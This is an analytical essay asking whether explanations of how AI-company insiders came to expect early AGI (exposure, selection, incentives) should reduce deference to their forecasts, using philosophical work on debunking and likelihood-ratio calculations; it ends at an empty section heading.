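# Whether explaining how insiders came to their AI views should change deference to them

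## Insiders, their forecasts and three explanations of why they hold them

People who build the most capable AI systems tend to expect faster progress and larger consequences than people who follow the field from outside. Outsiders often explain this difference by saying that the builders see more, took the job because they already held these views, or profit from holding them. These explanations may well be correct, but it is a separate question whether they give anyone a reason to trust the builders' forecasts less. The question matters in practice because ministries, investors and students choosing a degree all rely on those forecasts.

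A small version of this dispute took place in an online forum, over an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025) argued that growing computing power and better algorithms could carry AI past human ability in various domains by 2028. It opened with confident forecasts from three company heads, and a reader objected that nobody takes tobacco executives seriously on the safety of tobacco. Todd answered that the forecasts concerned capabilities rather than harm, and that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. A reader replied that carmakers have reasons to exaggerate, since the promise of faster cars influences how far governments favour the car and subsidise research into it. Todd partly conceded, saying he would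 neither wholly defer to the carmakers nor wholly ignore them.

Both sides have a case, since carmakers have prototypes on closed tracks but also marketing departments with a motive to exaggerate. The exchange leaves open how much that motive should reduce the trust that access to the prototypes earns. The comparison also makes AI forecasts look easier to check than they are. Anybody with a stopwatch can check a car's top speed five years later, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so an AI company that promises too much can more easily argue afterwards that it delivered.

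### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person who works at, leads or recently left a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Leaders, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, speak and raise money for their companies. Staff use unreleased models every day and often own shares, but few of them publish forecasts under their own names. Former staff can speak more freely, though some keep their shares, and their knowledge of unreleased work soon goes out of date. One reader in the carmaker discussion would give no weight to the head of a car company but was willing to hear from its workers and technicians, preferably off the record, as a useful if biased source.

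Most of the forecasts newspapers report come from leaders, so "what insiders think" often means what three or four chief executives have said on stage.

### What they forecast

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay by the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, collects the leaders' statements. In January 2025 Amodei expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years. A year later he said that, if the exponential trend continued, AI could not be more than a few years from beating humans "at essentially everything". In autumn 2024 Hassabis thought AGI could come in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he considered three to five years probable. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* gives Hassabis's October 2026 forecast as two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. Other outlets report different earlier figures for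 Hassabis, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

Forecasters outside the companies have given much later dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). In an April and May 2026 survey, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, about two decades after Hassabis's. The gap does not seem to come from a lax definition on Hassabis's side, though differing definitions could explain part of such a gap. LEAP asked about AI that outperforms experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed a demanding test, which is to train it only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

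The gap is not new. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared an earlier forecast by Amodei, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, with a study in which the average expert expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were a little too optimistic and most others expected slower progress than occurred, so the slower forecasts are not necessarily more realistic.

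### Three kinds of claim

An insider's position helps most with claims about what AI systems do today. Companies hold test results, usage records and whole models that outsiders never see. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI that automates AI research relied substantially on non-public evidence. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists internal research evaluations, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. Despite this inside evidence, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, given the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

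Insiders also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, rejected this, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Legg thought Astra didn't meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, an AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He kept his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Legg works for a competitor, so anyone who explains Brockman's announcement by his employer's interests can explain Legg's doubts in the same way.

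Insiders need more than access to forecast how capable systems will be by a given date. They may have tried the next model and may know the plans for the one after it. Beyond that, they are extrapolating trends, many of which outsiders can look up. Todd set about the same limit in the carmaker discussion, where he thought the companies were most worth hearing on specific capabilities due in the next two to three years. Hassabis's latest forecast for AGI falls just within that window, though his forecast from autumn 2024 fell well outside it.

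Access to models counts for much less when insiders make claims about what society will look like. Suppose an insider knows for certain that AI will make coding ten times as productive. 80,000 Hours points out that if coding is half of a software engineer's work, the engineer's overall productivity only roughly doubles, because deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues still take as long as before. An AI company might know the tenfold figure, but an economist or a manager at a bank may know better how much of an engineer's work is coding.

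Leaders often combine claims about AI's capabilities, when they will arrive and how they will affect society. In February 2025 Amodei wrote in a single sentence that possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with profound consequences for the economy and for security. A listener could sensibly give each of these claims a different weight.

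### Scaling

Most of the dates rest on a view about scaling, which means improving AI models mainly by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. A language model learns by predicting missing text. Its developers compare each prediction with the real text, adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of pieces of data. More computing power allows more parameters and more data. Researchers noticed that each tenfold increase in computing power brought a steady gain across many tests. They call this pattern a scaling law and had published papers on it by 2020. 80,000 Hours says the computation used in training grows more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective each year, so "effective" computing power grows roughly twelvefold a year. People who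 followed this work saw GPT-4 as a continuation of the trend.

Growth in the size of training runs has since slowed somewhat, and companies have gained more from reinforcement learning and from letting models think for longer. In reinforcement learning, companies strengthen whatever reasoning led a model to a correct answer. A forecast based on scaling now depends partly on researchers finding new sources of progress as existing ones run low.

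### Why people defer

Most people can't check a bet like that for themselves and can only decide whom to believe. Deference means moving one's own opinion towards someone else's because that person holds it, without checking their reasons. A reader defers to Amodei if they bring their own date forward because the head of Anthropic named an early one, but not if they work through the data on computing power and end up agreeing with him.

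A civil servant planning school curricula does not have a year to study machine learning first, and even a university specialist cannot inspect a model that a company keeps private. Refusing to defer to anyone does not help the civil servant much, because the plan will still rest on some assumption about the pace of AI progress, stated or not.

Deference can mislead others when people don't disclose it. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raises the suspicion that most people who quote a date for AGI have never formed an independent view, and that their dates come from the same ten or so people. Someone who hears "2030" from fifty acquaintances may then count fifty pieces of evidence when there are only a few. The essay recommends that people say whom they are deferring to, and how.

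It is natural to defer to the people who know most about AI, and 80,000 Hours observes that people who know more about the technology seem to expect AGI sooner. But the people who know most about frontier models are largely those who chose to build them and are paid by the companies to do so.

### Exposure, selection and incentive

An origin explanation is an account of what caused someone to hold a belief, as distinct from the reasons they give for it. Three such explanations dominate arguments about insiders.

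The exposure explanation is that insiders hold their views because they see evidence that others do not. An engineer who watches an unreleased model fix a fault that her team couldn't fix in a week will expect more of next year's products than a customer who has only used last year's. Altman's change of tone may be an example. OpenAI presented results from o3, a model trained to reason, in December 2024, and in January 2025 Altman said the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". The timing is equally consistent with his being impressed by what he had seen and with his having a new product to promote.

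The selection explanation holds that insiders share a belief because people who held it joined or stayed, while others stayed away or left. For example, a 2019 graduate convinced that large language models will change everything might apply to OpenAI, while one convinced that they are a dead end might go into genomics. A survey of OpenAI's staff some years later would then include only the first. Selection can also happen outside the companies. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, compares superforecasters in general, who in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2047, with a group of superforecasters called Samotsvety, who gave about 28% by 2030. Samotsvety focuses on AI, which introduces selection bias because forecasters who already take fast progress seriously are more likely to join such a group.

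The incentive explanation is that insiders believe or say something because it brings them money, status or belonging. A chief executive who needs investors to pay for a data centre has a reason to tell them that it will soon run an extraordinary AI system. He might say so while privately expecting much less, or he might come to believe it because everyone around him does.

It is easy to attribute insiders' forecasts to incentives, but hard to establish how incentives affect them. In the carmaker discussion, one participant noted that OpenAI projected revenue of only about $100–120 billion for 2029, which is modest for a company that expects AGI before then. Todd suggested that OpenAI might think investors would not believe a higher figure. Another participant asked whether OpenAI was then telling the truth when it predicted AGI soon and lying when its accounts implied otherwise. The objection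 is fair, because if incentives can explain both a bold forecast and a cautious one, a listener cannot use them to decide which to discount.

All three explanations can be true of the same person. A researcher may have joined Anthropic in 2021 because she expected scaling to work, own shares that have since made her rich, and work daily with models that nobody outside the company has used. The fact that she owns shares does not rule out that she has learned something from the models.

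### A false claim and an uninformative source

If a chief executive would have forecast AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence, listeners have reason to disregard his forecast, but not to think AGI by 2030 less likely than they did before he spoke. Evidence that the forecast is false would have to be about AI itself, such as a limit on chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so after one more doubling their supply can grow only as fast as new factories open.

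The likelihood ratio makes the difference exact. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false; at 1 the evidence says nothing. With invented numbers:

- Executive A says "AGI by 2030" with probability 0.9 if it is coming and 0.3 if it is not. Ratio: 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.
- Executive B says it with probability 0.9 either way. Ratio: 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.

A listener who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplies those odds by the ratio. Hearing A raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%, while hearing B leaves the listener at 20%. The executive's forecast would push the listener below 20% only if he were more likely to say "AGI by 2030" when it is not coming by then than when it is, and a wish to impress investors does not make that true by itself. So "he would say that anyway" can be a reason to give a forecast no weight, but it is not a reason to expect a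 later date. Philosophers call it debunking to lower confidence in a belief by explaining how it arose, and they disagree about when this succeeds.

Discounting the speaker also does not weaken any public evidence he cites. For example, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. A listener who gives a chief executive's opinion no weight still has to decide how to interpret that trend.

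## When the origin of a belief counts against it

In 1961 G. A. Cohen, later a well-known political philosopher, chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school almost on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), while the truth of others depends on the world ("it is raining in Boston"). He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too. Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

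Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, turns Cohen's worry into a puzzle about how to tell harmless irrelevant influences from harmful ones. She calls an influence irrelevant if it helped to produce a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Parents, schools and birthplaces influence nearly everything anyone believes, so if every such influence made a belief irrational, hardly anyone could rationally believe anything. But someone who learns that a hypnotist planted her belief that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it. Cohen gave up on the puzzle and proposed to set such "morose meanderings" aside.

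Whether an influence is irrelevant also depends on the belief. Working at OpenAI has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, but it greatly affects what an employee knows about OpenAI's unreleased models.

### Causes that are also reasons

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a case where a belief's origin doesn't count against it. He believes that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes his belief and gives him a reason for it. Since the cause of a belief can also be a reason for it, "you only believe that because you saw the test results" is hardly a criticism.

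White distinguishes two ways an unflattering explanation of a belief can count against it. A blocking debunker prevents the belief from being justified in the first place, whether or not anybody knows about it; wishful thinking might be one. With an undermining debunker, the belief is justified until its holder learns where it came from. Disputes about AI insiders are mostly about undermining, since they concern what a listener should do after learning how a forecast arose.

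White doubts that origins have much force of their own. He suspects Cohen's real trouble is that people as clever and well informed as he is disagree with him. To test this, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any students it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the best explanations of the worry lead back to disagreement, now with hypothetical students. Vavova thinks White has this backwards. If a dictator has brainwashed an entire population, nobody dissents, yet a citizen who discovers the brainwashing still has good reason to doubt what she believes. Her example is convincing, and it implies that even when everyone at a company agrees, an explanation of how they came to their forecasts can still count against those forecasts.

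If origins can matter by themselves, it would be useful to have a rule for when they do. White considers two tempting ones and rejects both as general principles:

- Truth Sensitivity: a belief is in trouble if its holder learns that she would have held it even if it were false.
- Explanatory Relevance: a belief is in trouble if its holder learns that the fact she believes in plays no part in explaining why she believes it.

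A standard counterexample to the sensitivity rule is a grandmother who sees her grandson running about and concludes that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. Yet seeing him run about is excellent evidence that he is well. Explanatory Relevance fails for beliefs about the future. Tomorrow's sunrise does not cause anyone to expect it today, and if that counts against the expectation, it also counts against every forecast about AI, early or late.

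### The stuck gauge

White also discusses a car's fuel gauge. A driver believes her tank is full because the needle points to full, and then learns that the needle is stuck there. She no longer has a reason for her belief, because her only reason was the reading, and she would have got the same reading from an empty tank.

A person's own belief is not usually her evidence for what she believes. Cohen, for example, relied on arguments for the distinction, not on the fact that he accepted it. So even if he would have accepted it whatever its merits, learning this would not take away his evidence as discovering a stuck needle takes away the driver's.

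A student who defers to Cohen, accepting the distinction without having read the arguments, is in a different position. She treats his belief as evidence that the distinction is sound. Once she learns that Oxford would have given him this belief whether or not it was sound, she has no reason left to accept it. Cohen might be entitled to keep his belief after the same discovery, even though the student has to drop hers.

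The same distinction applies to arguments about AI companies. Suppose an engineer at Google DeepMind expects AGI by 2030 because she has spent years studying how models improve with computing power. An outsider tells her that she would expect it anyway, because everyone she has lunch with does. She can check her data again and find that it still supports her forecast. But suppose a minister moved his own forecast earlier only because she seemed so confident. He has now been told that she would have been confident in any case, and he has no other evidence to check. Explaining where insiders' beliefs came from therefore weakens the case for deferring to them more than it weakens the insiders' own reasons for those beliefs. An insider may reasonably dismiss such an explanation even when the public should take it seriously.

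The two positions can be hard to tell apart because people forget their reasons. Suppose a researcher worked through the case for scaling in 2021 and now remembers only that she found it persuasive. She is in effect deferring to her earlier self, and she should care whether she was weighing the evidence then or following the crowd.

A gauge that moves with the fuel level but always reads a quarter of a tank too high is still useful to a driver who knows about the error. Similarly, if financial interest led every chief executive to give a date exactly five years too early, listeners could add five years and keep deferring. But they don't know how large the error is, or whether it is the same for everyone.

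### Vavova's independent reason

Vavova builds her own account on an invented experiment. A volunteer watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. At home she finds an email from the experimenters saying that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in one way, and that all of those participants found the data compelling. The experimenters can't tell her which group she was in.

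The volunteer cannot dismiss the email by arguing that she saw from the data that pet therapy works, so she must have been in the lucky half. An experimenter need not worry about her own reading of the data. Someone could have secretly primed her too, just as she could be a brain in a vat, but she has no evidence of it. The volunteer, however, has learned that there is a 50% chance she was primed. She should worry more if the chance were higher, say 70%, and less if it were 30%.

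Vavova draws a principle from this: to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think that she is mistaken about something, she must revise her confidence in it, insofar as she can. Being "mistaken" includes being unreliable or overconfident. A reason is "independent" if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments that led her to it. The words "insofar as she can" allow for cases where she knows that an influence has distorted her judgement but not in which direction.

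On this principle, Cohen probably should have lost some confidence. After his years at Oxford, he still regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to find philosophical truth, yet their graduates held opposite views. If there is a fact of the matter, something was leading one group astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard group. Vavova then alters the story. Suppose that W. V. Quine at Harvard had been charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford dull. Harvard's students would then have been more likely to accept their teacher's opinions uncritically. Cohen could have kept his view with more justification, because this reasoning doesn't assume that the distinction is sound.

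The independence requirement rules out two arguments people make about AI. One is the outsider's argument that AGI is obviously decades away, so those who expect it soon must have fallen for their own marketing. The other is the insider's argument that AGI is obviously close, so the people who joined early must have seen further than everyone else. Both assume an answer to the disputed question of when AGI will arrive. Either side could instead appeal to evidence that doesn't, such as how often people with large financial stakes misjudge their own industry. "He has shares, so he could be biased" is a start, but it only establishes a possibility, as in the experimenter's case.

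A more demanding principle would require people to lose confidence unless they have positive independent reason to think themselves reliable. White is suspicious of this demand because it leads towards a very general scepticism, since nobody can check all of her beliefs without relying on any of them. Vavova agrees, so she asks for revision only where there is positive reason to suspect a mistake.

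This defence works for a person's own beliefs, but much less well for someone else's. A listener deciding whether to defer to Sam Altman can set aside everything he believes about AGI and still have plenty of other beliefs to reason from. She can ask for positive evidence that heads of AI companies are good at predicting when AGI will arrive, and not defer until she gets it, without becoming a sceptic about anything else.

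### Probability against explanation

Vavova's principle leaves open what makes a belief's origin a reason to suspect a mistake. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) give an exact answer in *Debunking Debunking*. In one example, Carlos learns that Bob got an A in Alice's class and infers that Bob is a good student. Then he finds out that Alice gives everybody an A. This isn't evidence that Bob is a bad student, but the A no longer supports Carlos's belief. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, whereas evidence that Bob is a bad student would be a rebutting one.

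Their general condition is that a person's reason J for a claim P loses its force if and only if she learns that the following does not hold:

p(J | P) > p(J | not P)

J must be more probable if P is true than if P is false, so the likelihood ratio must be above 1. If J is a chief executive's forecast and P is "AGI by 2030", this becomes a test of whether to defer to him. Bourget and Mendelovici add that the test is not specific to minds. It applies both to Carlos learning about Alice's marking and to a driver learning about a needle. How someone came to a belief matters only so far as it reveals something about these probabilities.

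Their opponents are explanationists, who hold, roughly, that a belief is undermined when its holder learns that no suitable fact explains why she has it. Bourget and Mendelovici answer them with the case of Gabby. In childhood, a random cosmic event gave her the belief that ripe Gala apples are red and fixed it so firmly that nothing could ever strengthen or weaken it. She later sees many ripe Gala apples, all of them red, and then learns about the cosmic event. Although the apples never affected her belief, she is still justified in holding it because she has seen them.

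An explanationist can fall back on applying the test to each of a person's reasons, asking whether there is a proper explanation of how Gabby came by it. Bourget and Mendelovici offer a counterexample to that version too. Ken wakes up after a party knowing only that he is in either Los Angeles or Barbie Land. He dimly sees someone in a judge's robe and, being sexist, concludes that it is a man. He then hears the person addressed as Judge Ken, whom he knows to be the one male judge in Barbie Land. The robe is now worthless as a reason, since in Barbie Land a robe suggests a woman. Yet the explanation of why he saw a robe is still in order, because Judge Ken was standing there, which fits Ken's conclusion that the person is a man.

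Gabby's story would also fit an AI researcher who became certain at fifteen, from reading a science fiction novel, that machines would overtake people in her lifetime, and whose mind no experiment could have changed. Twenty years later, she also has good data. By Bourget and Mendelovici's test, the data support her belief even though the novel does not. But someone who defers to her learns nothing from the bare fact that she expects AGI soon, because she would expect it whatever the data showed. He would have to ask her to describe the data, and he would then be starting to rely on the evidence instead of deferring.

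They also point out that a chain of reasoning can fail even when each step holds. Suppose Vera gets an A+ from Fred, so she is probably a good student, and good students tend to get into Excellent University. But Fred sits on the university's admissions committee and likes to block his best students. The grade is still evidence that Vera is good, and being good still helps in general, but the grade is no longer evidence that she will get in. Something similar could happen with product demonstrations. An impressive demonstration suggests that a company has a strong model, and strong models suggest that AGI is nearer. But if the company put its best people on demonstrations only when its long-term research had stalled, an impressive demonstration would not be evidence that AGI was near.

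The test's weakness is that it requires probabilities, which an explanation of a belief's origin seldom includes. Most insiders' forecasts are probably at least slightly more or less likely to be made if AGI is near than if it isn't. Bourget and Mendelovici favour the view that justification comes in degrees and can be lost in part. That view fits insiders' forecasts better than treating each one as either sound or worthless.

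### Which origins do the damage?

Some philosophers still defend explanationism. Barker, in *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, asks when and why learning a belief's origin gives someone a reason to abandon it. In one of his examples, you seem to remember eating a durian for breakfast, and a friend confirms that she watched you do it. In the other, she tells you that she watched you take a drug that erases recent memories and replaces them with vivid false ones about unusual fruit. You learn what caused your belief in both cases, but only the drug gives you a reason to drop it.

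If insiders' forecasts come from working with AI models, that counts in favour of an engineer's opinion, at least about the models she has tested. People who say "of course they believe it, they work there" sometimes mean this, but sometimes mean that working there would lead people to believe it whether or not it was true. Only the second explanation is a reason to give insiders' opinions less weight.

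Barker divides existing accounts of when a belief's origin counts against it into two kinds. On modalist accounts, a damaging origin reveals that the belief could easily have been false, or that the person would have held it even if it were false. Explanationist accounts look at whether the belief has the right explanatory connection to the facts. Barker sides with the explanationists but rejects one of their leading proposals, that a belief needs an explanatory connection to the domain of facts it is about. Some respectable philosophers think that "either Biden is president or unicorns are pink" can be true although the world contains no either-or facts, only the plain fact about Biden. On one reading of the proposal, they would have to give up every either-or belief they hold, which Barker thinks can't be right. He proposes instead that a person has a reason to give up a belief if she thinks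 it has no explanatory connection to whatever makes it true.

This handles the durian well, but it has trouble with forecasts. The event that would make "AGI by 2030" true presumably hasn't happened yet, so it can't explain anyone's present belief. Barker also counts a connection in the other direction, where the belief helps to bring about the fact. A chief executive whose conviction helps to get AGI built might then pass the test, while a superforecaster who predicts the same date would fail it. Barker allows that some claims may need nothing in the world to make them true. But he accepts that beliefs in such claims are immune to this kind of debunking, and if forecasts were among them, even a forecast implanted by a hypnotist would be immune. Barker would need to find some present fact that makes a claim about 2030 true, so the probabilistic test is easier to use for forecasts.

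### Debunking the other side

Most debunking happens during a disagreement in which the debunker has taken a side. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick talked about politics at length without settling anything. Putnam attributed this to a complex of emotions and judgements that kept Nozick from a certain kind of sensitivity. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks what would entitle someone to make such a diagnosis.

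He rejects the quickest argument for calling an opponent biased, which is that I am right and my opponent is as clever and well informed as I am, so only bias can explain his error. Anyone could use this argument against anyone, including people who know far more. We can sometimes fairly infer bias when an opponent fails to respond to overwhelming evidence, as with intelligent members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen the photographs from space. But few disputes are that one-sided, and the dispute over the date of AGI is not.

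Self-knowledge is another possible reason to discount dissent. The philosopher Richard Fumerton wrote that he could discount some of his colleagues' dissent because he thought he knew himself better than they knew themselves. Ballantyne objects that biased thinking feels the same as unbiased thinking to the person doing it. He compares the debunker to a pilot at high altitude, where lack of oxygen ruins people's reasoning but leaves them sure that it is fine. The pilot needs an oxygen detector, because she can't rely on her own reasoning to recheck her fuel calculation.

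The most promising route in Ballantyne's list starts from a factor known to distort judgement. Suppose you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest, and the man in the next seat thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the playing, because parents are poor judges of their children's performances. But if he judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students, you may no longer have good grounds to discount his opinion.

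A chief executive praising his company's next model seems to be in much the same position as Aksel's father. A long run of dated forecasts, scored by outsiders, might counteract his partiality and make him more like the professional judge. Access to unreleased models gives him more information but doesn't make him less partial, just as a better seat in the hall wouldn't make the father less fond of his son.

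Ballantyne warns that this strategy can undermine the debunker's own view if the same factor applies to her. A professor who says that people in AI companies believe what their colleagues believe may be influenced by colleagues too. People spot bias in others more readily than in themselves, so they ought to suspect that they have missed such parallels.

He also notes, in passing, that a listener can have reason to discount witnesses who are not biased. A juror who knows that a lawyer went looking for experts who favour her client shouldn't be impressed that they all agree, even if each one is honest. The selection explanation of insiders' views works in the same way. Auditions explain why everyone in a choir can sing in tune, but not why any particular member can. A company's hiring may similarly explain why nearly all its staff expect AGI soon without explaining why any one of them came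 to expect it. Some may have had excellent reasons before they applied, but their agreement is less impressive if hiring explains it.

### When the right response is to find out more

A researcher whose closest friends all work at AI companies is a more typical and harder case than hypnotists and proud fathers. Those friendships are enough to cause some unease about her forecast, but they don't oblige her, or anyone who relies on her, to abandon it. It is often better to investigate than to guess how much to discount the forecast.

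One could try to find out whether she expected AGI soon before she met these people or only afterwards, but that may be impossible to establish, since people often misremember how their opinions formed. More evidence about AI itself can also settle the matter, because her friends' influence stops mattering once the independent case for a forecast is strong enough. Or someone without those friends could look at the same evidence. A government might ask a company to show its internal test results, in confidence, to a few economists and engineers with no stake in the company. There would be less reason to worry about her friends' influence if these reviewers arrived at similar dates, but if the results didn't change their views, the government would have learned that access alone does not produce the insiders' view.

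An ordinary reader with nothing at stake can reasonably ignore the unease, but a ministry about to spend a large part of its budget is less justified in doing so.

### Judging the arguments directly

Asking where a belief came from may seem like a distraction. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that what matters is whether the reasons for a belief are good. If they are, a person whose upbringing led him to the belief can count that as good luck. On this view, people judging claims about AI should look at the evidence on computing power, algorithms and chips instead of asking who owns shares.

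The advice to judge the evidence directly is good for anyone able to follow it, but Vavova's volunteer shows why it can fail as a general policy. She did this, but the priming affected her judgment, so she will find the data compelling again if she rereads it while still primed. Insiders who answer every question about their motives by pointing to their arguments are in her position if those motives have affected how they weigh arguments, and the same is true of their critics.

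Many people can't follow the advice. Vavova imagines a layperson who believes that Barosaurus was a small, lithe dinosaur and learns that the world's leading palaeontologists think it was enormous. The layperson should defer to them, even if they happen to be wrong. Ballantyne adds that anyone who tried to check every piece of testimony would never finish, so judging a source to be biased is partly a way to limit how much one has to check.

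A subtler problem is that the arguments readers see depend on who chooses to write. Someone who thinks AGI is imminent has a strong reason to write about it, while someone who thinks it is a century away may well prefer to write about something else. A reader who weighs every argument fairly can still see a one-sided selection. Assessing the evidence therefore includes asking who writes about AGI and why.

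Dworkin's view does usefully limit how much weight to give a person's motives. If an engineer explains why she expects a particular bottleneck to ease, her stock options are a reason to check her figures more carefully. Once a competent person has checked them, the options are no longer a reason to doubt the figures.

### Sceptics have origins too

People who explain insiders' beliefs by their careers should expect their own beliefs to be explained the same way. It is easy to tell an unflattering story about a sceptic, such as a professor who trained in methods that compete with large neural networks and built her reputation on them. She has never been able to afford to train a large model, has no access to the unreleased ones, and has told audiences for twenty years that this approach would stop making progress. If she had joined OpenAI in 2018, she might now be as confident as anyone there.

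Sometimes two such explanations cancel out. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence, because his investors need to hear it, and the professor would predict it for 2080 whatever the evidence, out of pride. A listener should then defer to neither of them, nor should she settle on the midpoint, 2055. She should keep whatever date she had before she heard them.

Both sides' beliefs have origins, but one origin may be more damaging than the other. Quine might have been magnetic and Ayer dull, in which case personal charm would have swayed Quine's students more than Ayer's. Likewise, a fortune in shares may distort judgement more or less than a reputation does. Deciding which requires evidence about how money and pride affect judgement, independent of the question of AGI.

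The items in the professor's story also affect her forecast in different ways. Pride could push it in a predictable direction. Lack of access leaves her working from older information, which is still evidence, without pushing her forecast in any particular direction. It would therefore be a mistake to treat her lack of access as equivalent to the executive's shares.

A constant motive cannot by itself explain a change of opinion. Demis Hassabis has always had an interest in Google DeepMind's success, so that interest alone doesn't explain why his reported forecast for AGI shortened between 2024 and 2026. Someone who favours the incentive explanation could reply that competition for money and staff grew fiercer in that period. That may be true, but they would need evidence that the pressure changed when the forecast did. The professor's story can be checked in the same way. If her doubts softened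 as models improved, pride was not determining her answer. If her doubts stayed the same through several generations of models, a listener has more reason to suspect that they would have done so however the models performed.

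## What probability says about selection and incentives

White, who doubted that a belief's origins have much force of their own, also describes a party whose host, Adam, lets in only people who believe some claim p. Adam's rule explains why everyone at the party believes p, but not why any one guest does. Each guest believed it before she arrived, and she still has whatever reasons she had then.

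The rule does matter to a guest who sees fifty people who agree with her and grows more confident in p. With Adam at the door, she would have seen fifty believers whether or not p was true. Once she knows about the rule, it screens off their agreement, meaning that the agreement is no longer evidence for p.

White also considers a version in which Adam knows whether p is true and lets in only people who are right about it. A guest who believes p can then infer that p is true. If Adam instead lets in only people who are wrong, she should conclude that p is false. Adam's choice of guests didn't cause her belief in either case, but it affects whether she should keep that belief because his choice depends on whether p is true.

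An AI company that turned away anyone who doubted that AGI was near would resemble the original Adam. If it instead hired people because their earlier predictions about AI models had come true, it would be a little more like the host who admits people who are right, and its staff's opinions would deserve more weight.

### Twenty employees who agree

Let p be "AGI by 2030", and suppose that a competent judge believes p with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Her belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, enough to move a listener from 20% to about 27%. If twenty such judges make up their minds independently and all believe p, their ratios multiply:

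1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

Twenty people who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin flip move the listener's odds from 1:4 to about 830:1, a probability of 99.9%.

This is the reasoning behind the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent judges, each better than chance, becomes almost sure to be right as their number grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the formula for such judges, in which the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides. A hundred judges who split 60 to 40 therefore provide as much evidence as twenty who all agree.

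If p were true, independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would split roughly 60 to 40 in favour of p. The chance that twenty of them would all believe p is about 1 in 27,000. A listener who finds complete agreement should suspect that something besides independent judgement produced it.

If the company hires only believers, all twenty employees will believe p whether or not it is true. The ratio is then 1 / 1 = 1, and the listener's probability for p stays at 20%. Even a slight suspicion of such hiring has almost the same effect. Suppose she sees a 1% chance that the company hires only believers and a 99% chance that it ignores applicants' opinions. The probability of finding twenty believers is then about 0.01004 if p is true and 0.01000 if it is false. The ratio falls from 3,300 to 1.004, because unanimous belief is certain if the company hires only believers and very unlikely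 if it ignores opinions.

Real companies probably select less strictly, since believers may simply be more eager to apply. Suppose a believer is three times as likely as a doubter to join the staff. Believers then make up about 82% of employees if p is true and 67% if it is false. A randomly chosen employee who believes p has a ratio of about 1.23, and twenty who agree have a combined ratio of about 60. This is much less than 3,300 but still substantial. The objection that "they select for believers" is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless the selection is nearly complete or the listener can't tell how complete it is.

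### What selection leaves intact

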